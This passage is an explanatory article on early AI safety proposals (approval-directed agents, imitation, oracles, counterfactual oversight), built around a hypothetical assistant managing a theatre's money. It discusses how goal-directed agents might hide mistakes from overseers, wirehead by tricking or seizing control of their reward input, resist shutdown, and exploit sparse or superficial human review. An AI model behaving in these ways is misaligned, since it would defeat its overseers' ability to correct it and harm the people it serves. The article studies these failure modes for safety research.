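# Imitation, approval and prediction as AI safety proposals before large language models

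## What imitation, approval and prediction meant to safety writers before 2018

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than the people who run them. Between about 2008 and 2017 it was a small field, and most of its writers pictured a program that takes whatever actions best achieve its goal. A minority asked whether a capable system needed such a goal. They proposed systems that copy a person (imitation), do what a person would rate highly (approval), or only answer questions (prediction).

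Three people did most of this work. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, Jessica Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in the same city, and Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI and later ran its language model alignment team.

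### Goal-directed agents

A goal-directed agent chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome. Decision theory makes this exact. Every possible outcome *o* gets a number U(*o*), its utility, which records how good that outcome is for the goal. The agent also has beliefs P(*o* | *a*), the probability of each outcome if it takes action *a*. For every action it computes the expected utility

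EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose that Dora, who manages a small theatre, has £10,000 that the theatre will not need before the end of the year. She gives an assistant program one goal, to make the bank balance on 31 December as large as possible, so its utility is the balance in pounds. A savings account will certainly turn the money into £10,200, and a fixed-term account at another bank will certainly turn it into £10,400. A stock fund offers a 60% chance of £12,000 and a 40% chance of £9,000, for an expected balance of 0.6 × 12,000 + 0.4 × 9,000 = £10,800. The program therefore ranks the fund first, the fixed-term account second and the savings account third, as a sensible bookkeeper might.

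But the assistant can also cancel the theatre's fire insurance and collect a £1,500 refund, which brings the balance to £11,500. If there is a 1% chance of a fire that would empty the account, the expected balance is 0.99 × 11,500 = £11,385, so the assistant cancels the insurance. Dora wanted the theatre insured, but she took that for granted and left it out of the goal.

Safety writers expected mistakes of this kind to be common, and to get worse as systems improved. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own cameras. In a real case from 2002, Bird and Layzell used a search program to design an oscillator circuit, and it produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. As Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Alignment for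 Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a more capable system finds more such loopholes, so greater skill can lead to a worse result.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) briefly explains why this is a danger and not just a nuisance. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable agent has reason to take resources that people are using and to deceive or resist anyone who would change its goal. If Dora's assistant could foresee that she would renew the policy, hiding the cancellation would raise its expected score. This picture dominated the discussion. In October 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander still described it as the ruling one in Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, naming it after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and asking whether advances in machine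 learning called for another.

### The same budget without the goal

Expected utility is calculated from beliefs P and utilities U, and a predictor supplies only the beliefs. If Dora asks a predictor what her balance will be if she buys into a fund, it might answer that there is a 60% chance of £12,000 and a 40% chance of £9,000. Its designers score it only on accuracy, and the money moves only if Dora acts. Taylor and colleagues said that a system "has beliefs" about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function, and is an agent if it pursues goals through a series of actions. By these definitions, a system can have beliefs without goals. Safety writers called a system that can only answer questions an oracle.

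Soares and Fallenstein traced the distinction between prediction and action to two formal problems. In the first, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, a program receives one bit from its environment at each turn and must predict the bits that follow. Marcus Hutter extended this in 2000 to a program that also writes an output at each turn. The output affects what the environment does next, and the program is scored by the reward it collects. Soares and Fallenstein thought the second problem was the one that mattered, because an intelligent machine has to act as well as forecast. The minority's proposals can be read as attempts to get useful action from something closer to Solomonoff's predictor.

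An imitator chooses its actions by predicting what a particular human would do and then doing it. From Dora's past decisions, for example, it might estimate an 85% chance that she would choose the savings account, 13% for the fund, 2% for the fixed-term account and 0% for cancelling the insurance. These actions and their probabilities form a base distribution. The imitator may take the most likely action or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and either way it doesn't cancel the insurance. Christiano called this design a "copycat". In Arbital's copy of *Against mimicry*, he says its main attraction is the assurance that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". He still thinks the approach is seriously flawed, because a machine with different abilities cannot copy a person exactly, and an inexact copy doesn't provide that assurance.

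An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how Dora would judge them, which may differ from what she usually does. In Arbital's copy of *Approval directed agents*, Christiano has the agent estimate the rating that a human, called the overseer, would give each action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. Dora would rarely think of the fixed-term account herself, but she would rate it above the others once she had thought it through, so the agent opens one.

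| Option | Expected balance | Chance that Dora would choose it | Rating she would give it, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | £10,200 | 85% | 0.6 |
| Fixed-term account | £10,400 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Stock fund | £10,800 | 13% | 0.4 |
| Cancel the fire insurance | £11,385 | 0% | 0 |

The goal-directed agent follows the second column and cancels the insurance. The imitator follows the third and will most often pick the savings account. The approval-directed agent follows the last column. A predictor could fill in the whole table but would do nothing further.

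Christiano grouped imitation and approval with a related approach he called narrow value learning, in which the system takes the actions the user would prefer it to take. In Arbital's copy of his post on the subject, he called all three "act-based agents" because they rely on the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He also noted their shared drawback, that they have only as much foresight as the user. If the fund really is the better place for the theatre's money and Dora is wrong to be cautious, the approval-directed agent will repeat her mistake, and the imitator usually will too.

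Christiano did not claim that the family had a sharp boundary. Someone watching a chess game may have preferences about the next move, keeping the bishop, winning, the respect that a win would earn the team that built the program, and living a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before, and he wrote that he could not say exactly where in such a series the danger begins. Dora's wishes broaden in the same way, from this transfer to the year's balance to the survival of the theatre.

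### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data. In supervised learning, engineers give the program many inputs, each with its correct answer, and adjust it until its own answers match. Supervised learning on Dora's old accounts could produce an imitator of her, with each quarter's situation as the input and her decision as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions without being given correct answers, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more of it. Its policy is the resulting rule for how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning comes closest to the theory's goal-directed agent, and Amodei and colleagues gave its growing promise as one reason they expected safety problems to become more pressing.

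Copying people was already ordinary practice, though few engineers called it that. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The exceptions he named, reinforcement learning and game playing, were the areas that concerned safety researchers most. He worried that the copying methods might stop working and that developers would then replace them or add something else to them, but he did not expect the methods themselves to become dangerous as they scaled up.

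Anyone who wants a system to stay close to a human needs a way to measure the distance, and the usual one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) × log₂(P(*a*) / Q(*a*)), summed over all actions *a*,

where the answer is in bits and zero means that the two are identical. Let P be a system that always chooses the savings account, and let Q be Dora. The divergence is log₂(1 / 0.85), about 0.23 bits, which is small. A system that always bought into the fund would score about 2.9 bits. One that sometimes cancelled the insurance would score infinity, since Dora never does that and the formula then divides by zero.

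The choice of reference matters a good deal. If the system is the reference instead of Dora, the one that always picks the savings account is infinitely far from her, because she sometimes buys into the fund. According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), developers of language models later came to use the measure regularly in reinforcement learning, to keep the new policy near a more familiar one.

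### What machines could do in 2014 to 2017

The proposals date from years of fast progress on narrow tasks. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, had become good at labelling images, and by 2015 they could write short captions for them. Other networks learned to play many Atari video games by reinforcement learning. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, and Taylor and colleagues noted that the company had combined supervised learning, reinforcement learning and simulated play.

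No system of the period could write fluent prose on any subject a user chose, and the proposals reflect this. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano asked how a programmer might define approval. His "easy case" assumed a machine, which he did not have, that could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The program could then query the machine about how Dora would rate an action after a few hours' thought. He also considered harder cases, including one in which the machine could handle only precise mathematical statements.

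Two years later, Taylor and colleagues listed as a research problem how to train a program on a particular person's answers so that it would answer questions in natural language as that person would. They doubted that imitation would work for difficult tasks such as designing a new type of jet engine, because the program might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that could be harder than teaching a machine engineering directly.

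### The proposals and their dates

The table below begins with a paper on oracles by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and ends with Armstrong's paper on the same subject from five years later. It also lists three of Christiano's posts, Taylor's paper on quantilizers, the research agenda she published with her MIRI colleagues, and an experiment in learning from human comparisons by Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind.

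| Date | Author | Work and place of publication | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | *Thinking Inside the Box*, in the journal *Minds and Machines* | Confine a powerful AI to answering questions, and ask how safe that would be |
| 1 December 2014 | Christiano | *Approval directed agents*, on his blog | Take the action that the overseer would rate highest on reflection |
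| 19 September 2015 | Christiano | *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on his blog | Seek a method that joins approval, which suits weak systems, to imitation, which suits powerful ones |
| 2015 | Taylor | *Quantilizers*, from MIRI, then at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference | Pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution |
| 1 April 2016 | Christiano | *The informed oversight problem*, on his blog | Have the system give its overseer a report along with each action |
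| 2016 | Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues | *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda | Make robust imitation and informed oversight two of eight research topics |
| June 2017 | Christiano, Leike and colleagues | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a preprint, then at the NIPS conference | Train a system on a learned prediction of which behaviour people prefer |
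| November 2017 | Armstrong | *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a preprint | Score an oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer |

The dates of Christiano's posts need some care because he wrote them for a blog on Medium, but many readers now find them as copies on Arbital, a defunct site for explanatory articles that survives on mirrors. Arbital's index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 of them. Arbital dates its copy of *How common is imitation?* to 4 February 2016, but the original post may be earlier. The reference list in Taylor and colleagues' paper gives the Medium dates of six other posts, and the table's dates for September 2015 and April 2016 come from that list.

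The blog's title can also mislead, because Christiano used "AI control" to mean the whole problem of getting capable systems to do what their users want, which most writers now call alignment. Since about 2023 the term has had a narrower meaning, measures to keep a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. "Alignment" was first defined in terms of goals. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein defined an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That definition excludes predictors and imitators, which have no goals to pursue, however safe or useful they may be. Christiano's wording, in a note titled *AI alignment topics*, was "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", which leaves open whether the system has goals.

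## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

In December 2014, Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it for a long time. The agent predicts this rating, so the overseer does not have to rate anything when the agent acts.

The forecast will usually be uncertain. Suppose Dora's assistant also looks at a government bond and estimates a 70% chance that she would rate it 0.9 and a 30% chance that she would rate it 0.2. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The forecast for the fixed-term account is 0.8, so the assistant opens that account.

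### Judging the action or judging the outcome

About a year later, in Arbital's copy of *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote V(*a*) for the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection. He compared an agent that maximizes V with one that maximizes a utility function U. A careful designer would not set U to a bank balance. In Arbital's copy of *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano took the utility of a whole possible world *w* to be how good he would judge that world after an idealized process of reflection. The two agents then follow these rules, where E means the expected value given the agent's beliefs:

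- Goal-directed: choose the *a* that maximizes E[U(*w*) | *a*].
- Approval-directed: choose the *a* that maximizes E[V(*a*)].

Under U, the human judges outcomes and the agent works out which action leads to the best one, whereas under V the human judges the action itself, based on their own sense of what it will lead to. If only the assistant can tell that the stock fund is the better choice, an assistant with the right U buys it because Dora would like the result, while one that maximizes V doesn't because she would rate buying it low.

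Christiano thought that V was far easier to define. Judging worlds means evaluating a future that may last billions of years and be as alien to us as our lives would be to the first farmers. He expected this to take knowledge that humanity does not have. He argued that the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more, to judge an action well enough to guide the agent.

Christiano illustrated this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which. But to steer the agent to the right choice, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent has. People can do that much reflection with help from AI systems, and their verdicts can then serve as training data. Christiano said that this moved the idea from "very speculative"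 to "something we could literally build today".

### The weaker of two judges

The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. An approval-directed chess program, for example, plays the moves its overseer would think good, even if other moves are better. Christiano conceded this limit in *Approval directed agents* and gave several reasons for thinking it tolerable.

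Because the rating is hypothetical, one overseer can guide many agents, and an agent can act in a second on a judgement that would take the overseer hours. The imagined overseer can also have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The rating can apply to small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore. If the agent makes billions of such choices a second and the imagined overseer thinks hard about each, the system could be much smarter than the overseer. The overseer can also improve, since one approval-directed system can help to oversee a stronger one. Christiano called this bootstrapping, and in Arbital's copy of *Approval-directed bootstrapping* he suggested that a weak agent thinking for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one.

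These reasons deal better with a slow overseer than with an ignorant one. A weak chess player will find more in a position in six hours than in six minutes, but may still miss what a grandmaster sees at once. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a March 2026 post otherwise sympathetic to the idea, makes this objection. An AI set to invent new technology may consider plans that rely on concepts its overseer has never encountered, and a forecast of the overseer's opinion is then no guide to whether those plans are good.

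### What happens when the designers make a mistake

Christiano accepted the limit because he thought approval-directed agents would be more forgiving of error. He first pointed to lock-in, meaning design decisions that nobody can reverse later. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, and the same may be true of its decision theory (its rules for choosing under uncertainty), its prior (the beliefs it starts from) or its treatment of infinite quantities. With an approval-directed agent, its designers have to settle very little about these in advance. If its decision theory leads to a repugnant action, the overseer would rate that action low and the agent would not take it. The agent can also change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if the overseer would approve.

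The argument works well for technical choices such as the prior, but the proposal still depends heavily on how the overseer is defined. Christiano argued that if the designers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, a rational one would approve only of actions that looked reasonable to them, since they would otherwise notice the bug, fix it and end the overseer's influence. He thought a botched description of a person would probably fail harmlessly and would be unlikely to describe some other intelligent mind. He was more concerned that even the right person might change during long reflection and come to care less about the real world or decide that it was a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

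Christiano argued that approval-directed agents would fail gracefully, using the example of an apathetic overseer who evaluates proposed actions only superficially. The agent would "just behave lackadaisically", he wrote, and people would soon notice, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users with all its ability.

Whether this is right depends on which mistakes a careless overseer makes, because an agent that takes the top-rated action will choose whatever the overseer's carelessness overrates most. Suppose Dora is bored and gives 0.5 to anything that sounds ordinary and 0 to anything alarming. Her assistant will do something ordinary. But if one of the options reads "cut yearly overheads by £1,500", she might give it 0.7 without asking which overhead, and the assistant will cancel the insurance after all.

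Two people raised versions of this problem in comments on Arbital's copy of Christiano's later post on act-based agents. In the post, Christiano compared the right behaviour to the middle of a massive crater of good-enough behaviours. An agent that landed anywhere inside the crater would ask its user what to do, avoid manipulation, and improve from there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that a system predicting a human might learn that the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the human's values slightly wrong, and kill its users as a result. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, because it is easy to predict that people don't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. Ryan Carey thought the crater argument was fair for actions drawn from those that humans take, but wrote that a system that optimizes could still end up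 at an extreme that nobody had foreseen.

Christiano's answer is convincing about killing the user, because a crude model of people is enough to know that the user would mind. It is less convincing about the insurance, since the assistant would need a fairly detailed model of Dora to know that she objects.

Christiano also claimed that an approval-directed agent has no motive to hide its mistakes, whereas a goal-directed agent does because its users would correct it if they knew. In *Abstract approval-direction* he imagined an agent that receives a firm instruction to shut down but calculates that it would serve its users better by running. The agent shuts down anyway if its overseer would rate that action highest. He also discussed a more extreme case from Yudkowsky, in which an agent considers taking apart its user's brain to learn everything inside. Christiano wrote that it "doesn't take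 a genius" to predict that the user won't approve.

The claim holds as long as the overseer in the forecast knows what the agent is doing. If the assistant forecasts Dora's reaction to a summary that leaves out the insurance, the omission doesn't lower the approval it predicts. An agent trained on real ratings could also gain by choosing actions whose description alone distorts the reader's judgement. Christiano noted that this incentive exists only when a human sees the action, but that some safety researchers still considered it a deal-breaker.

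### The bridge

The overseer also needs a sensible way to give ratings. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano illustrated this with an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, and an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of being about to collapse. Driving is best if the bridge is sound, and waiting is best if it is about to collapse. The agent cannot tell which is the case, so driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. The agent drives despite the risk of disaster, because the ratings depend only on whether it chose the best action, not on how bad a mistake would be.

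The table shows this scheme beside the two repairs that Christiano suggested. The figures for the repairs are illustrative.

| How the overseer rates | Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how good the outcome is | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
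| | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| By what the agent knew beforehand | Drive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the ratings reflect outcomes, a needless wait lowers the rating by only 0.005, while a collapse lowers it to zero. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.995, so the agent waits. How much risk the agent will take depends on the size of the penalty for delay. With a penalty of 0.005, it refuses any crossing with more than a 0.5% chance of collapse. If the overseer set the penalty at 0.05, the agent would drive at 1% and refuse only above 5%.

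Under the other repair, the overseer ignores its private knowledge that the bridge is safe and gives a high rating only to the best choice given the agent's own evidence. Driving then earns a high rating only if the agent knows that the bridge is safe. The overseer must therefore know what the agent believed, which may be hard to find out. Christiano recommended using both repairs, and added that in high-stakes settings the overseer should sometimes rate "consult the real overseer" highest even when the agent has already guessed the answer.

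Rating actions by their outcomes brings utilities back into the design. The overseer has to assign numbers to a safe arrival, a delay and a collapse, as the designer of a goal-directed agent would. But these numbers cover only the consequences the overseer can foresee from one decision, and the overseer doesn't have to decide what the whole future should look like.

### Three ways to define approval

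To write the program, a designer needs a definition of approval that the machine can use. Christiano considered three kinds of machine, from easiest to hardest to work with.

In the easy case, where the machine can handle ordinary language, the program queries the machine for the rating the overseer would give each action. The designer can specify a wiser overseer by rewording the query.

A machine that can handle only exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output *y* on input *x*", needs the overseer's considered judgement written out as mathematics. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) had tried something similar, precisely specifying a goal by reference to what people would conclude on reflection. He claimed only that the goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and did not consider it an adequate solution to the control problem. He was hesitant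 about applying such definitions to approval, but found it promising that they offered any way at all to approach such an extreme case.

Christiano felt least comfortable with a machine that can only learn from examples. At each time step, the agent predicts the approval each available action will receive, takes the action with the highest prediction, and records what it observes next. The overseer can rate any action at any time, including past ones, and the agent updates its predictions. Because the agent learns about approval only from these ratings, it will conclude, if it is clever enough, that "approval" means whatever rating the overseer eventually enters.

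Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI would reach the same conclusion about its reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but safety writers use it as a model of a perfect reinforcement learner. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argued that reinforcement learners have an incentive to wirehead, meaning to get reward by manipulating the reward sensor directly. If Dora typed in AIXI's rewards by hand, it would trick her or take the keyboard whenever that gained it more reward.

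The approval-directed learner also depends on what Dora types, but it doesn't plan to change what she types. AIXI would evaluate tricking her by how much reward would follow, while the approval-directed learner evaluates the trick by how she will rate it, which is presumably badly. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) says that approval-directed agents maximize approval of individual actions and do not plan to maximize approval overall. In 2025, Filan interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a similar training method that optimizes each action for a human's view of whether it is generally good.

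The protection is incomplete. Christiano pointed out that the agent's forecast depends on its predictions about itself, because what the overseer types later depends on what the agent does now. If the assistant expected to trick Dora into praising tricks, it would forecast high ratings for tricking her, and the forecast might come true. The agent might also act on false ratings that it expected someone else to enter. Christiano called the scheme "quite a lot better than AIXI" but said he wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

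### Counterfactual oversight

Learning from examples requires real ratings, and people can rate only a few of the decisions that a fast machine makes. Christiano proposed counterfactual oversight, in which a human rates a few randomly chosen decisions and the system acts as if any decision might be rated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from technology, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to him for the project, titled *Counterfactual Human Oversight*.

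In Arbital's copy of *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano described the procedure for systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads, say, 0.001% of the time. It consults a person only on heads, and the person may answer long after the decision. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on the prediction as if it were a real answer. A trading program that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten of them to its overseer, who could spend half an hour on each.

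A system that could predict people perfectly might not need the ten ratings. Christiano kept them because they give the system a definite event to predict, keep the overseer in practice, and supply training data while the system doesn't yet understand people well. He thought that if the predictor was strong, any failure would be either a prediction error or a mistake the human would also have made. A weak predictor would make more mistakes, but these would be about what the overseer wants, and the system would have no preferences of its own to conflict with the overseer's.

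Christiano came to see the method as a strict form of ordinary supervised learning, which can fail when the world has changed since engineers collected the examples or when a pattern in the examples doesn't hold elsewhere. In Arbital's copy of *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he proposed choosing which decisions to label only after the system has made them. As long as the system can't predict the choice, the labelled decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them will also behave well on the others. This argument largely removed his earlier doubt that training with human judges could define correct behaviour for a powerful system, rather than just give it useful information.

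The guarantee covers typical decisions, but one bad decision may be enough to cause a disaster. At a review rate of 0.001%, a person is very unlikely to review that decision, and a review afterwards may come too late. Christiano acknowledged in Arbital's copy of *Concrete approval-directed agents* that trial and error cannot correct problems for which even a few failures are unacceptable.

That post gave a more detailed protocol. Most actions go ahead at once. For a small share, a second learning program decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human scores both the proposal and the challenge as +1 or −1, with help from other approval-directed agents, and the system must propose a new action. Christiano stressed that someone could write the code for this protocol immediately, but he didn't expect it to match the best systems in most domains. A program that flies a drone, for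 example, learns more easily from how the flight goes than from explaining each motor command to a person.

### Approval inside the agent

Dora's assistant has to decide which records to read and which calculations to run before it can forecast her ratings. If it chooses them to make the forecast more accurate, it is still pursuing a goal internally. Christiano proposed that approval should guide these internal decisions too, so the assistant would run a calculation because Dora would rate running it highly.

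Christiano thought that this internal approval-direction might be safer than maximizing approval. An overseer will sometimes give high ratings to bad actions she doesn't understand, and an agent that maximizes her ratings might find and take those actions. But to find such actions, an internally approval-directed agent would have to search for her mistakes, and she would disapprove of that search. *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of a reasoning process that looks for unknown security flaws in software in order to get maximal approval.

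One objection is that checking every action for approval leads to an infinite regress. A computer has to move data between registers to work out whether the overseer would approve of anything, so it cannot first check whether she would approve of moving the data. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs don't evaluate every step either. They move data because that is the next instruction, which the programmer chose because it would help achieve the goal. An approval-directed program can likewise follow instructions and rules of thumb that someone selected because they lead to approved actions.

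This removes the regress, but it doesn't show how to get approved steps from a system whose internal workings come from training. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano distinguished two standards. One judges every internal decision by its effect on V(*a*), the approval of the final action. The other gives each internal decision *i* its own function V*ᵢ*, which ranks the options available at that step. He preferred to use V*ᵢ* where possible. Backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting the connections in a neural network, can be seen as a crude version of the V*ᵢ* approach, but if the approximation is too crude, the internal steps may still end up optimizing for V(*a*).

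He wasn't very worried about that possibility. A faulty line of reasoning would tend to produce an action with a bad score, and he found it hard to see how an error within a single action could do irreversible harm. He said less about how a system built from approved parts would behave as a whole. It might make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand, and he didn't know whether a clean theory of such systems existed. In 2014 he thought that a blind search over many possible agents, selecting those that behaved well in tests, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one. An agent that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later changed his mind and thought such a search probably could.

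### Christiano's own worries

Near the end of the 2014 post, Christiano listed his three biggest concerns. One was whether an approval-directed agent would generally be as useful as a goal-directed one, or only if its overseer were extremely powerful. Another was whether people could define such an agent by examples, or would first need a shared vocabulary with the machine. He was cautiously optimistic about both.

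He thought the most important concern was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed, and suggested working through various concrete scenarios to learn more.

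## Imitation: copying what a human would do

An approval-directed agent still searches for the action with the highest rating, and Carey worried that this search could end at an extreme action nobody had foreseen. An imitator does what it predicts a particular person would do, without searching for the highest-rated action.

### The case for the copycat

In Arbital's copy of *Against mimicry*, Christiano wrote that the copycat "cleanly rules out most of the possible catastrophic outcomes". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This explanation doesn't require a theory of the user's values. Dora's assistant leaves the fire insurance alone because Dora does, so nobody has to write down why she cares about it or work out what she would conclude on reflection.

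Christiano thought the obvious objections to imitation were less serious than they looked. A person is never in a machine's situation, but she could operate the machine by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as the machine's. If she notices things that the machine's sensors miss, the predictor forecasts her behaviour from the sensor readings alone. If she is bad at the task, as most people would be at steering a robot arm by hand, one AI system can handle the basic motions for her and a second can learn to copy the pair. Predicting how a human would solve a problem need not be a roundabout way to solve it, because the predictor can use any algorithm as a tool, and a planning algorithm may be a good way to forecast someone's plan.

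Taylor and colleagues reached the same idea from a different starting point. They thought nobody could write a full objective for a general-purpose system by hand. One partial remedy is for the system to stop and consult its operator whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. They asked what would happen if consulting the operator became the whole objective, so that the system always did what a trusted human would have done after some thought. They argued that if the system did this correctly, the result would be no worse than if that human had had the system's abilities. This guarantee depends on the human, who could do a lot of harm with such abilities.

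Engineers also knew how to build systems that copied people, as Christiano had shown with his examples of labelling, translation and transcription. Reinforcement learning and game playing were exceptions, but even they were moving towards imitation. Designers of reinforcement learning systems struggled to write rewards that produced the behaviour they wanted, and some were turning to imitation instead. Christiano also pointed to a recent Go program that had learned by copying experts.

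Cohen and Hutter still defend the case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including Krueger's argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a system that copies human decisions will probably learn to plan.

### The robot that always fails

Christiano's own objection concerns machines that cannot do exactly what the person does. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks but needs 10 seconds to do it, whereas it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

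She would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But she never does this herself, so the measures of similarity count it as a bad imitation. Let *s* be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly, so that it fails in the remaining 1 − *s*. With the human as the reference, the KL divergence is

D(robot‖human) = *s* × ln(*s* / 0) + (1 − *s*) × ln((1 − *s*) / 0.05).

The first term is infinite whenever *s* is above zero, so the robot closest to the human is the one that never stacks the blocks. For that robot, the first term is zero and the rest is ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, about 3.0 nats or 4.3 bits.

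With the robot as the reference instead, the formula becomes

D(human‖robot) = 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / (1 − *s*)).

This is infinite for every value of *s*, because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. The measure therefore can't be used to choose among the robots.

| Robot | Chance of doing what the human does on a given trial | D(robot‖human) | D(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
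| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | infinite |
| Fails half the time | 2.5% | infinite | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite |

An observer who has to tell the robot from the human reaches the same verdict, because only the robot stacks slowly, while either might make the stack collapse.

The infinities come from the exact zeros in the example, but replacing a zero with a small probability gives nearly the same result. If the human stacks slowly once in a thousand trials, D(robot‖human) is smallest when the robot's slow stacks and collapses occur in the same ratio as hers, 1 to 50, so it fails about 98% of the time. If instead the robot can manage a 3-second stack in 1% of trials, D(human‖robot) becomes finite, and it is smallest when the robot fails in the other 99%, because slow stacks don't match anything she does.

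Christiano concluded that the copycat's guarantee is unavailable and, in a case like this, undesirable. He thought the sensible fallback was to maximize either an outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But he still thought direct imitation was worth trying to fix, because maximization has problems of its own.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. His *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them things, recording what they typed, and training a system to predict it. Many fast copies of that system could then do the group's work. In the discussion below the post, he said he didn't see why an approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fail to do what Christiano wanted. Such a predictor gives every possible next action a probability and updates on what the people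 actually do, which amounts to minimizing D(human‖robot). He granted that an imitator with too few examples, or a poor approximation, could fail as the robot does, but he expected a predictor to learn every human ability it was capable of learning. He thought the complaint that we really want the blocks stacked was just a wish for a safe general AI.

Cohen's reply works if the imitator's shortfall is temporary, since more data and a larger model may eventually let it do what the human does. It doesn't help a robot whose arm is too slow, because D(human‖robot) doesn't reward a slow stack, however much data there is. How much this matters depends on what the system has to copy. The people Cohen's imitator copies only press keys, which a program can also do. Christiano wanted to copy a human working with AI assistants, and as the assistants improve, the pair may remain more capable than any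 system trying to copy it.

### Small errors over many steps

A program that copies actions affects what it will see next, unlike a program that labels pictures. Suppose engineers record a careful driver and train a program to steer as she does. The recording contains almost no views from the edge of the road, because she rarely goes there. If a small error takes the program to the edge, it has few examples to follow, and its next error is likely to be larger.

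Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the imitator's error rate, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

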